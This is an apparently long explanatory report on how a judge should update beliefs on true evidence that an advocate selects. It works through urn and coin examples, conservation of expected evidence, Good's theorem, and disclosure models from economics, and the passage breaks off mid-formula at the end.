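# Robust inference from adversarially selected evidence

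## The problem: true evidence chosen to mislead

Adversarially selected evidence is true evidence that an interested party picks from a larger body to influence someone else's belief. A defence lawyer picks which witnesses to call, a drug company picks which trials to publish, and a newspaper picks which events to print. Economists study such choices under the headings of disclosure and persuasion, and lawyers, statisticians and philosophers have their own literatures on them. They all ask how much a person should change their belief in response to evidence that someone else chose. In this report, the judge is the person who must form the belief, whether or not there is a courtroom, and the advocate is the interested party who holds the evidence and decides what to show.

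*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a simple case in which a "clever arguer" has to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The buyer cannot look inside. The law forbids the arguer to say anything false, but not to leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds do bear more often than empty ones, and then mentions other favourable signs.

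Each statement is valid evidence, and a judge who reasons by probability theory is supposed to take account of all the evidence. So the judge apparently has to become more confident that the box holds a diamond every time the arguer speaks. But if a box has enough features, some of them will point to a diamond whatever is inside, and the arguer can mention only those. A judge who takes each statement at face value will end up believing whatever the arguer's employer wants, even though nobody has lied and no single step looks like a mistake.

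### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic of updating is easiest in odds. The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is relative to another before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

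posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

The tutorial *Bayes' rule, odds form* works through a murder mystery. Before any clues, Professor Plum is half as likely as Miss Scarlet to be the killer, so the odds are 1:2. The victim was killed with a lead pipe. If Plum were the killer, he would use a pipe 60% of the time, and if Scarlet were, she would use one 6% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 10:1. The posterior odds are 10:2, which makes Plum five times as likely as Scarlet to be the killer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that when pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply.

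The clever arguer exploits that last fact. Yudkowsky replaces the box with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with even prior odds. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2:1 in favour of the heads-biased coin. Someone flips the coin ten times and reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. At face value that gives 2 × 2 × 2, or odds of 8:1. With a hundred flips, the tails-biased coin will yield about 33 heads, and an advocate who reports only ten of them takes the face-value odds to 1,024:1 in favour of the wrong coin. The same flips contain about 67 tails, so an advocate for the other side could report ten of those and get 1,024:1 the other way.

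A naive judge multiplies in this way, treating selected evidence as if it were a random sample. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) uses the related term "naive belief" for what a judge would believe if they assumed the advocate had disclosed the result of every experiment.

The naive judge's error is to condition on the item alone instead of on the fact that the advocate showed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that an outcome bears on a hypothesis only together with the conditions under which someone observed it. The advocate's choice is one of those conditions. This is why Yudkowsky answers the coin question by saying that the probability could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker named those three flips.

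### Pool, capacity and selection rule

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean model of what evidence the advocate has and what the advocate can do with it, building on a 1981 model by the economist Paul Milgrom. The advocate knows the truth and holds a pool of N pieces of evidence, but can show at most K of them, a limit called the capacity. A newspaper, for example, has limited space. The evidence is verifiable, which means the advocate can withhold an item but cannot forge one. A selection rule specifies what the advocate shows in every case, given everything the advocate holds and knows.

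In the laboratory version, an urn is red or yellow with equal probability. The advocate sees the colour, draws N balls with replacement, and shows up to K of them to a judge, who guesses how likely the urn is to be red. The advocate earns more when the guess is higher, and the judge does best by reporting the probability they believe.

| Ball | Share in red urn | Share in yellow urn | Likelihood ratio, red to yellow |
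|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 4.5 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| D | 10% | 45% | 0.22 |

The judge's best reading of a message depends on the advocate's selection rule, and the best selection rule depends on how the judge will read messages. In an equilibrium, the advocate selects as well as possible given the judge's reading, and the judge reads correctly given the advocate's selection. Farina and colleagues focus on the equilibrium in which the advocate shows the K most favourable balls, but the same game has others in which the advocate shows fewer balls or the choice depends on the colour of the urn. A judge who knows the whole set-up may therefore still not know which rule is in use.

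### Selecting, lying and honest error

Selection differs from lying because every item the judge sees is real. It also differs from honest error, such as when a yellow urn produces an A ball, which happens one time in ten. Such errors average out as the sample grows, but selection gets worse as the pool grows because there are more misleading draws to choose from.

Psychologists call part of this paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues define in *Artful Paltering* as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. They distinguish it from stating falsehoods and from passively omitting information. The advocate with the coin palters by announcing three heads and omits information by not mentioning seven other flips. Farina and colleagues also distinguish concealment, where the advocate shows less than the capacity allows, from selection, where the advocate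 chooses which items fill it. If K equals N, only concealment is possible.

Real advocates have good reason to prefer these methods to fraud. Dai and colleagues note that falsifying drug data is less common than hiding or delaying it, and usually draws harsher penalties. Merck delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK concealed evidence from trials that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, only about 41% met the one-year deadline. Lateness doesn't prove a motive, but it means a doctor reading the published record at any given time sees only part of the evidence.

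The tobacco industry selected evidence systematically. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this strategy. Scientists test two actions, one of which works half the time and the other slightly more often. A propagandist collects their genuine results and passes on to policy makers only those that make the better action look worse. Under many settings, the scientists learn which action is better while the policy makers become nearly certain that it is the other one. The effect weakens when policy makers listen to more scientists directly. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner conclude that misleading the public does not require fraud, which is often less effective than subtler methods.

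They describe their policy makers as rational updaters, which somewhat overstates how well the policy makers reason. The policy makers take every result at face value, and can count the same result twice when it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. The simulation is therefore evidence about how badly such naive judges do, not about the limits of probability theory.

### Conservation of expected evidence

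There is a test that any proposed way of reading selected evidence has to pass. Yudkowsky calls it conservation of expected evidence, in an essay of that name, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the average of the posterior probability, over everything the judge might see, must equal the prior. The derivation splits the hypothesis H into the cases where evidence E turns up and the cases where it does not:

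P(H) = P(H, E) + P(H, not E) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

If seeing E would raise the judge's probability, then not seeing E must lower it, and the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the judge's current probability. The same holds for estimates of a quantity. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives the example of an analyst whose prior for a success rate is centred on 1/2. The analyst considers two trials and expects zero, one or two successes with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Those results would give estimates of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which average to 1/2 when weighted by these probabilities.

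Yudkowsky's example of a judge who fails the test comes from the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 description of witch trials. A wicked life was taken as proof of guilt, and so was a virtuous one, because witches were said to feign virtue. If either answer about the accused's life would raise the probability of guilt, the judge should have raised it before asking.

The naive judge fails too. Suppose the advocate has 50 balls and shows the best three. Taken at face value, three A balls have a likelihood ratio of 4.5³, or about 91:1, which raises the judge's probability of "red" from 50% to 98.9%. Fifty draws will almost always include at least three As if the urn is red, and will about 89% of the time if it is yellow. When a yellow urn yields fewer, the advocate can usually still show two As and a B. Averaged over both urns, the naive judge's probability of "red" after seeing the message is about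 98.6%. The judge could have predicted nearly all of this rise from 50% before any ball was drawn.

The judge's posteriors must be averaged over the evidence the advocate would actually show. The naive judge sees no problem because, if the three balls were drawn at random, the posteriors would average 50%. A cynic who rates the box lower whatever the seller points to makes the same mistake in the opposite direction.

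### Why ignoring the advocate is also a mistake

A judge who ignores all evidence passes the test trivially, because a belief that never changes always averages to the prior. Such a judge also learns nothing from the evidence, so conservation is necessary but not enough.

The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and traces a forerunner of it to 1931. Let uᵢⱼ be the value of taking action j when hypothesis i is true, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible observations. Then

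Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

On the left the judge sees the observation before choosing the best action, while on the right the judge picks one action for all observations. The left side cannot be smaller, because a judge who sees the observation can still take the same action every time. It is larger whenever some observation would change the choice.

The proof does not require a neutral source. Eₖ can be "the advocate showed this message", provided that P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) is the real probability that the advocate would show it under Hᵢ. If the judge has that probability wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the naive judge would bet on red at 50:1, although the urn is yellow in about 47% of cases where an advocate with 50 balls shows three As.

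In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any argument one dislikes on the grounds that somebody filtered it. Someone who already knows the strongest points on their own side has no reason to infer from the opposing case that more evidence in their favour is being hidden, so the evidence they hear still counts for something.

There is a reasonable case for sometimes excluding evidence, though. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, separate a document's face-value signal (how likely it is to exist if the claim is true or false) from its disclosure signal (what the decision to disclose it suggests about the litigant's private knowledge). Their example is a robbery at 10:00 p.m. and a video of the defendant in a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video mildly favours innocence. But an innocent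 defendant might withhold it for fear that the jury will see it as a prepared alibi, while a guilty one shows it, and the jury might believe that only an innocent defendant would show it. All of them are rational, yet the video moves the jury towards the wrong conclusion. Bull and Watson conclude that a court concerned with the worst case should exclude evidence when the disclosure signal could outweigh the face-value signal. If the face-value signal is strong enough, every litigant who has the document shows it and the problem disappears.

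So exclusion is justified because the jury doesn't know the litigant's strategy, not merely because the litigant chose the evidence. Similarly, *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that, under plausible decision theories, Good's theorem does not extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise.

### What a judge may lack

A judge can be weak in several ways, and the remedies differ. The most common weakness is that the judge cannot inspect the full pool of evidence. *Inquisitive vs. adversarial rationality* describes judges in adversarial legal systems as mostly passive observers who rule on what the parties present and may not look for more evidence themselves.

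Not knowing the selection rule is a separate problem. Farina and colleagues assume that the judge knows N and K, but note that in many real settings the judge will not know N. In Dai and colleagues' drug-trial model, the harm comes entirely from this ignorance. If the judge knows that the company can run at most five extra experiments, the company can prove it is hiding nothing by running five uninformative ones and disclosing them all. Without a known maximum, the company cannot prove this.

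Other judges have the information but cannot compute the right update from it. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) considers the extreme case of a judge who averages whatever the advocates show without correcting for selection, though it acknowledges that the evidence suggests real people are sceptical, but not enough. Finally, a judge may be unable to follow the argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion, as when a layperson hears two experts disagree about a technical proof. Knowing how an expert chose what to present is little help to a judge who cannot tell whether it supports the claim.

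The available methods ask for different kinds of knowledge, and the ones that ask for less generally give a looser answer.

| Method | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| Exact update on the advocate's choice | The selection rule, the pool size and capacity, and the probability of each item under each hypothesis |
| Sceptical inference, which treats a missing item as an unfavourable one | Good grounds to think that the advocate had the item and could have shown it |
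| Commitment, which fixes a procedure before anyone sees the evidence | A way to verify that the advocate kept to the procedure |
| Lower and upper probabilities, the smallest and largest that fit what the judge knows | A set of possible selection rules that includes the real one |
| Tests that tolerate deletion | A limit on the share of the original observations that an adversary could have removed |
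| Hearing opposed advocates | Confidence that their interests conflict and that each can get at the evidence for its own side |
| Procedures for a judge who cannot follow the whole argument | The ability to check some small part of it |

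## Updating on the fact that an item was chosen

A judge who knows the selection rule, the size of the pool and the capacity can calculate exactly how much to update on a message. The judge must condition on the advocate's choice to send the message, not only on the items in it.

The judge therefore needs the probability that the advocate would send message m if hypothesis H were true. To get it, the judge goes through every pool s that the advocate might hold, multiplies the probability of that pool by the probability that an advocate holding it would send m, and adds up the results:

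P(m|H) = Σₛ P(s|H) × σ(m|s, H)

Here σ is the selection rule, written as a probability because an advocate may choose at random between equally good messages. It depends on H as well as s because the advocate may know the truth and select differently as a result. The advocate cannot forge evidence, so σ is zero for any pool that lacks the items in m. The judge computes this sum for each hypothesis, and the ratio of the two sums is the likelihood ratio of the message.

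The naive judge instead uses the probability of drawing the items in m at random. That gives the right answer if the advocate is equally likely under both hypotheses to choose those items once they are in the pool. This condition holds for an advocate who always shows the first ball out of the urn, but not for one who looks for the best ball.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky uses the Monty Hall problem to show that the same observation can support different conclusions depending on how it was selected. A contestant knows that one of three rooms contains money and picks door 1. The host then opens door 2, and the room behind it is empty. Whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule. Suppose the host always opens a door the contestant did not pick and always avoids the money. He has to open door 2 if the money is behind door 3, but he opens it only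 half the time if the money is behind door 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2:1 in favor of door 3, which has a probability of 2/3. If the host instead opens door 2 every time, whatever is behind it, the ratio is 1:1 and switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the probability of door 3 is zero.

### An advocate who shows the best ball

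The urns from the previous section show how large the correction can be. A balls, which favour red the most, make up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. B balls make up 25% of the red urn and 20% of the yellow one. Suppose the advocate draws N balls and shows the judge only the best one.

This advocate shows an A unless none of the N balls is an A. The probability of that failure is 0.55 multiplied by itself N times for the red urn, and 0.90 multiplied by itself N times for the yellow urn, so

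P(A shown | red) = 1 − 0.55ᴺ
P(A shown | yellow) = 1 − 0.90ᴺ

With one ball, the probability that the advocate can show an A is 0.45 if the urn is red and 0.10 if it is yellow, so the probability of red after seeing an A is 0.82. With ten balls, the likelihoods are 0.997 and 0.651. An advocate with a yellow urn can now usually find an A too, so the probability of red is only 0.60. With fifty balls, both likelihoods are almost exactly 1, and the judge's probability of red stays at 0.50.

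The advocate shows a B if the pool has no A but does have at least one B:

P(B shown | red) = 0.55ᴺ − 0.30ᴺ
P(B shown | yellow) = 0.90ᴺ − 0.70ᴺ

With one ball, the probability of being shown a B is 0.25 under red and 0.20 under yellow, so a B slightly favours red. With ten balls, the probabilities are 0.0025 and 0.32, so the odds are about 127:1 in favour of yellow, and the probability of red falls from 0.50 to 0.008.

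| Ball shown | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Each entry is the judge's probability of red after seeing the ball. These probabilities satisfy conservation of expected evidence, which the naive judge's did not. With ten balls, the judge sees an A about 82% of the time and becomes slightly more confident in red. About 16% of the time, the judge sees a B and loses nearly all confidence in red. Weighted by how often each ball appears, the posteriors average exactly 0.50.

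### Why favourable evidence can lower belief

B balls are more common in red urns, but when an advocate chooses which of ten balls to show, a B is very strong evidence for yellow. An advocate with a red urn would almost always have had a better ball to show. Only about one red pool in 400 has a B as its best ball, compared with about one yellow pool in three.

The same thing happens with any kind of evidence that varies in strength. Let f(x) be the probability density of an item of strength x, and F(x) the probability that an item is no stronger than x. An advocate who shows the strongest of N items will show x only if the other N − 1 are no stronger. When ties are rare enough to ignore, the likelihood ratio of the item shown is

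f₁(x) / f₂(x) × [F₁(x) / F₂(x)]ᴺ⁻¹

The part outside the brackets is the likelihood ratio the item would have if it had been drawn at random. The fraction in brackets is less than 1, because strong items are more common when the claim is true, so a randomly drawn item is less likely to fall below x. Each extra item in the pool multiplies the likelihood ratio by this fraction. For all but the strongest items, a large enough N turns evidence for the claim into evidence against it.

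Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, apply this reasoning to courtroom persuasion. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may reasonably become less confident of guilt. Their model allows for advocates who are only somewhat biased. A listener judges whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. A speaker who wants the answer to be "longer" shows one of them. The listener assumes that the speaker picks each stick with probability proportional to L₀^β, where L₀ is how strongly a naive listener would believe "longer" after seeing that stick. If β is 0, the speaker picks at random and the listener can ignore how the stick was chosen. As β rises, sticks only a little longer than five inches start to count against "longer". When β is very large, this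 happens over a broad range of lengths, since showing even an eight-inch stick implies that none of the others is longer.

So the judge has to believe that the source would have shown something stronger if it existed. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, work out when that belief is reasonable. Their example is a reference letter for a student applying to study mathematics, which reports only that the student is punctual and polite. Let h be the hypothesis that the student is good at mathematics, and n the event that the letter does not mention it. The praise does damage when

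P(n|h) < P(n|not h)

If a student's mathematics teacher writes a recommendation letter that praises only punctuality, the praise probably counts against the student's mathematical ability. The teacher knows how good the student is, wants to help, and will not lie, so they are more likely to leave out mathematics when they have nothing good to report. A tutor who meets the student once a term and knows nothing about their mathematics would leave it out either way, so the same praise from them is just weak evidence in the student's favour. Praising punctuality also does no harm in a letter that has already called the student a brilliant mathematician.

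The inequality covers only the omission. The judge still has to weigh the omission against whatever evidence the praise itself provides, and the formula for P(m|H) combines the two in one step.

Psychologists and political scientists have described a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. This could be a rational response to a weak correction from someone who would surely have produced a strong one if one existed. Glaeser and Sunstein (2014), in *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?*, give a different rational explanation, which does not depend on weak evidence. If an official denies a report of corruption in strong and detailed terms, supporters believe the denial, while critics take it as a sign of desperation. The critics doubt that the message is true, whereas a judge looking at a B ball knows that the ball is real. There may also be less to explain than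 there once seemed. Glaeser and Sunstein rely partly on experiments by Nyhan and Reifler from 2010, and Nyhan (2024), in *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, points to a later article of his arguing that the effect does not explain why political misperceptions last.

### When the advocate stops talking

An advocate often presents items one at a time, and it is not obvious when the judge's belief should fall. In the comments under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, one reader suggested that the judge should start from a lower probability as soon as a clever arguer begins to speak, to compensate for the coming bias. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that the probability starts at one half and rises with each new point, because each point rules out the possibility that the arguer had fewer points. It then drops sharply when the arguer says "therefore", because that rules out any further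 points.

Suppose an advocate has seen ten flips of the coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and reports every head, one after another, without saying which flips they were. After three heads, with the advocate still talking, the judge knows only that there were at least three, and the probability that the coin is biased towards heads is 0.59. After five heads, it is 0.81. If the advocate then stops, the other five flips must have been tails, and the probability returns to exactly 0.50. If the advocate stops after three, it falls to about 0.06.

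The drop depends on the advocate choosing to stop. Another commenter imagined an arguer who says "here's why" and is then killed by lightning. The judge should stay at about one half, since the arguer may have had plenty of good reasons left. The same commenter pointed out that a judge can sometimes find evidence against the advocate's position before the advocate finishes. People usually lead with their better arguments, so a weak opening suggests that the rest will be no stronger.

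### Is a committed arguer's case worth anything?

In *The Bottom Line*, the essay that introduced the clever arguer, Yudkowsky seems to recommend dismissing an advocate's whole case if the advocate would argue for the same conclusion whatever the truth. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the boxes' owners bid for the arguer's services. The owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper and only then fills in the reasons above it. Those reasons can't change how well the conclusion correlates with the contents of the boxes, because it has already been written. Yudkowsky concludes that the arguer's handwriting is evidence only of which owner paid more. He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer who first lists the signs on both boxes and then works out a probability of 85%. The inquirer would have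 written a different number if the signs had been different.

*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) replies that building a convincing case takes some skill, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot build one. If a convincing case is more likely to exist for a true claim than for a false one, then hearing such a case is evidence for the claim, whatever the arguer's motives.

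The formula gives one likelihood ratio for the conclusion and another for the reasons. If the arguer writes "box B" for whoever pays, and the bids don't depend on where the diamond is, then the conclusion is equally probable wherever the diamond is, so its ratio is 1 and the judge should ignore it. The reasons come from a pool that does depend on the box, so their ratio can be almost anything. Suppose the advocate with the urn can show three balls out of ten, and shows three As. A red urn yields at least three As 90% of the time and a yellow one only 7% of the time. The judge should raise the probability of red from 0.50 to 0.93, even though this advocate would have argued for red regardless. A single A chosen from a pool of fifty is no evidence for red, and a single B chosen from a pool of ten is strong evidence against it.

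Yudkowsky does not really hold the extreme view. He describes the essay as a caution about one's own thinking, and adds that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. He also allows that owners who expect a better case may be more willing to hire an arguer, so even the conclusion may carry some information. The reply is too optimistic if the pool is large, because it is then easy to build a convincing-looking case for a false claim too.

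Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, work out when an advocate committed to one side is worth listening to. In their model, the advocate searches for arguments in private and can hide the failures. Each attempt costs c and produces a favourable argument with probability p > 1/2 if the claim is true and 1 − p if it is false. Persuading the judge is worth U to the advocate, who decides after each attempt whether to continue.

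If searching takes no effort, the advocate keeps going until they have as many arguments as the judge requires. They will almost certainly succeed whether or not the claim is true, so the finished case is worthless as evidence. If searching does take effort, repeated failure makes the advocate pessimistic, and eventually it is better to give up. Advocates with false claims fail more often, so they give up more often. A case that reaches the judge can therefore count in the claim's favour, but only because some searches end in failure.

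The amount at stake therefore changes the value of an argument. Take p = 7/8, even prior odds, and a judge who asks for one argument:

| Value of success, relative to the cost of one attempt | What the advocate does | Probability of the claim after one argument |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Gives up after one failure | 0.875 |
| 6 times | Gives up after two failures | 0.81 |
| 8 times or more | Never gives up | 0.50 |

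The judge can partly make up for high stakes by asking for more arguments. When success is worth six times the cost of an attempt, an advocate who must produce two arguments gives up more readily, and a judge who sees both can raise the probability to 0.95. Felgenhauer and Schulte use this to explain why a small group of environmentalists can be more persuasive than a big firm with the same evidence.

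### When the judge does not know the pool size

Most of these figures depend heavily on N, which the judge often doesn't know outside a laboratory. If the advocate shows an A ball, a judge who thinks they drew one ball when they really drew ten will put the probability of red at 0.82 instead of 0.60. The error is larger with a B ball, where the judge will put it at 0.56 instead of 0.008. A single extra draw is enough to turn a B from evidence for red into evidence against it.

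A judge who can put probabilities on the possible pool sizes can add them to the sum:

P(m|H) = Σ_N P(N|H) × P(m|H, N)

Suppose the judge thinks that one ball and ten balls are equally likely, whatever the colour of the urn. Seeing an A then makes the probability of red 0.66. This is below the midpoint of 0.82 and 0.60 because an advocate with ten balls is more likely to have an A to show, so an A suggests a larger pool. Seeing a B makes the probability 0.33. A B is weak evidence for red if the advocate drew one ball, but it lowers the probability of red once the judge thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that the advocate drew ten instead.

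It is harder to say where these probabilities should come from. Felgenhauer and Xu (2021), in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, point out that the judge can work out the number of experiments in models where the advocate fixes it in advance, but generally cannot if the advocate decides after each result whether to continue. A judge who knows the advocate's costs and stakes can still work out the plan for when to stop, which is all the sum requires. This is how the judge in the table of stakes managed without knowing how many attempts the advocate had made. A judge who doesn't know the costs and stakes has to guess the plan.

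In a simple version of their model, with two kinds of ball and a capacity of one, Farina and colleagues show that their main predictions still hold when N is random and only the advocate knows it. But Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, finds that with large datasets, uncertainty about N changes who gains from selection. Gao's advocate can show as many observations as they like and does best by discarding some so that the rest look like a complete sample from a better state of the world.

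An advocate who has drawn 1,000 balls from a yellow urn holds about 100 As, 200 Bs, 250 Cs and 450 Ds. By keeping all the As, 56 Bs, 44 Cs and 22 Ds, the advocate can show 222 balls in the proportions of a red urn. The supply of As limits the size of this imitation. As are 4.5 times as common in the red urn, so the imitation can be at most 1/4.5 the size of the original pool. Gao proves a general version of this, in which the observations that matter are those with the highest likelihood ratio in favour of the better state.

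At face value, the 222 balls would make red practically certain. If the judge knows that the advocate drew 1,000, she can infer from the missing 778 that the urn is yellow. But if she thinks that pools of 222 and 1,000 are equally likely, the message could equally well be everything that an honest advocate drew from a red urn, and the probability of red stays at 0.50. The honest advocate therefore gains nothing by showing every ball, while the advocate with the yellow urn gets 0.50 instead of the zero he would have got by showing all of his. In Gao's model, this imitation becomes more widespread as the judge becomes less certain about the size of the pool, and it disappears as that uncertainty goes to zero.

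## What missing evidence shows

In sceptical inference, the judge treats a missing item as unfavourable. Under ideal conditions, an advocate who expects this has to disclose everything. Economists call this result unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved a version of it in 1981.

### How unravelling works

*BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023) illustrates Grossman's argument with a manager who wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. The firm's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The manager knows the value and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The buyer, who is the judge here, pays what they estimate the firm is worth.

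Suppose the buyer starts by offering a silent manager the average value, 1/2. Every manager whose firm is worth more than 1/2 then does better by proving it. The remaining firms are worth between 0 and 1/2, or 1/4 on average, so the buyer lowers the offer to 1/4. Now managers with firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 want to disclose too, which lowers the average value of the rest to 1/8. The offer to a silent manager keeps halving toward zero.

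Nobody has to go through these rounds in practice. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves the same result in one step. Let s be the buyer's estimate of a silent firm's value. Any manager whose firm is worth more than s discloses, so all the silent firms are worth s or less. But if their values range over everything below s, their average is less than s, and the buyer's estimate is too high. The only estimate that avoids this contradiction is the lowest possible value.

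In Milgrom's version, an advocate holds several pieces of evidence. The judge assumes each missing piece is as bad for the advocate as it could be, so the advocate gains by showing every piece that is better than that. This assumes the advocate can show them all.

### The conditions it needs

Unravelling requires all of the following:

- The judge knows that the advocate has the evidence. Otherwise, an advocate with bad evidence can pass for one with none.
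- The judge knows which way the advocate wants to push their belief. Otherwise, the judge cannot tell which evidence the advocate would want to hide.
- The advocate can prove what they know.
- Disclosure is free.

The judge must also draw the inference, which people in laboratory experiments often fail to do fully.

Smith shows what happens when disclosure has a cost, using a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. The cost c might be an auditor's fee or the harm from letting competitors see the information. A manager discloses only if the firm's value exceeds a threshold T, where

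T − c = average value of firms below T

If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is T/2, so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, managers stay silent about any firm worth less than 0.2, and the buyer correctly values a silent firm at 0.1. This model suits cases where everyone knows the manager has the information. For example, companies often redact parts of contracts that they have to file with the US securities regulator, and investors can hardly doubt that the company knows what the contract says.

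### When the advocate may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. His explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any such information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

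Suppose the advocate has nothing with probability p, and otherwise holds proof of the value x. The average value is μ, the lowest possible value is a, and F(x) is the probability that the value is no higher than x, with density f(x). An advocate who has proof discloses it if x is higher than the judge's estimate after silence, which is y. The silent advocates are therefore a mixture of those who have nothing, whose average value is μ, and those who are hiding a value below y. The judge's estimate has to equal the average of the mixture:

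y = [pμ + (1 − p) ∫ₐʸ x f(x) dx] / [p + (1 − p)F(y)]

Integration by parts turns the integral into yF(y) − ∫ₐʸ F(x) dx. Multiplying out and cancelling then gives

p(μ − y) = (1 − p) ∫ₐʸ F(x) dx

The left side falls as y rises and the right side grows, so there is exactly one solution, and it lies below μ. If the value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the advocate has proof half the time, then μ = 1/2, F(x) = x and p = 1/2, so

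½(½ − y) = ½ × y²/2
y² + 2y − 1 = 0
y = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

An advocate with proof discloses any value above 0.41. About 71% of silent advocates have no proof, and their values average 0.50. The other 29% are hiding values that average 0.21. The judge therefore estimates 0.41 after silence, which is the weighted average of the two groups.

When the value is uniformly distributed, the general solution is y = √p / (1 + √p), and a fraction √p of silent advocates have no evidence.

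| Chance that the advocate has nothing | Judge's estimate after silence | Share of silent advocates who have nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | none |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 95% |

Even a small doubt about whether an advocate has proof lets some advocates hide theirs. If only one advocate in a hundred has no proof, 9% of those who have it can hide it without being worse off.

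Smith points out that the equilibrium estimate is also the lowest one that any pattern of disclosure could justify, a result known as the minimum principle. A silent advocate would be worth 0.50 on average if advocates with proof always disclosed it, and also if they never did. The average is lowest, at 0.41, when they withhold everything below 0.41 and disclose the rest. So a judge who knows how often advocates lack evidence, but not how they decide what to disclose, can still rule out any estimate below 0.41.

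Investors can sometimes tell later that a manager withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, observe that managers may respond to bad news from another source by revealing that things are less bad than investors feared. In the example, suppose investors learn independently that the firm is worth less than 0.5. Their estimate of its value if the manager stays silent falls to 0.21, so a manager who was hiding a value of 0.35 now wants to prove it. Unless he has only just learned the value, investors can conclude that he was withholding it before.

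Smith thinks Dye's model fits drug trials well, because results arrive at times that investors cannot observe. It fits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm presumably knows something useful about its own earnings. Managers also disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue them for hiding it. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the risk of such lawsuits also leads managers to disclose less good news. If the law punishes managers for hiding bad news, silence can be reassuring, and a manager with good news has less need to prove it. A judge who ignores the penalties an advocate faces can therefore mistake a good sign for a bad one.

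### Several items, some of them missing

Most advocates hold more than one piece of evidence, and the judge may not know how many. *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) describes a firm with N independent projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. When the manager reports to investors, he knows each project's outcome with probability θ. He can prove any outcome he knows and leave out any he likes.

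Full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium in this model. If investors believed the manager reported every outcome he knew, they would assume he did not yet know the outcomes of the missing projects, and would give each one the ordinary chance r of success. The manager could then raise the price by leaving out the failures. The model has several more complicated equilibria, but Shin focuses on one in which the manager reports every success and omits every failure, which Shin calls the sanitization strategy.

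A project goes unreported unless it has succeeded and the manager knows it, so the probability that it is missing is 1 − θr. The probability that it is missing and has succeeded is r(1 − θ). The chance that a missing project is a success is therefore

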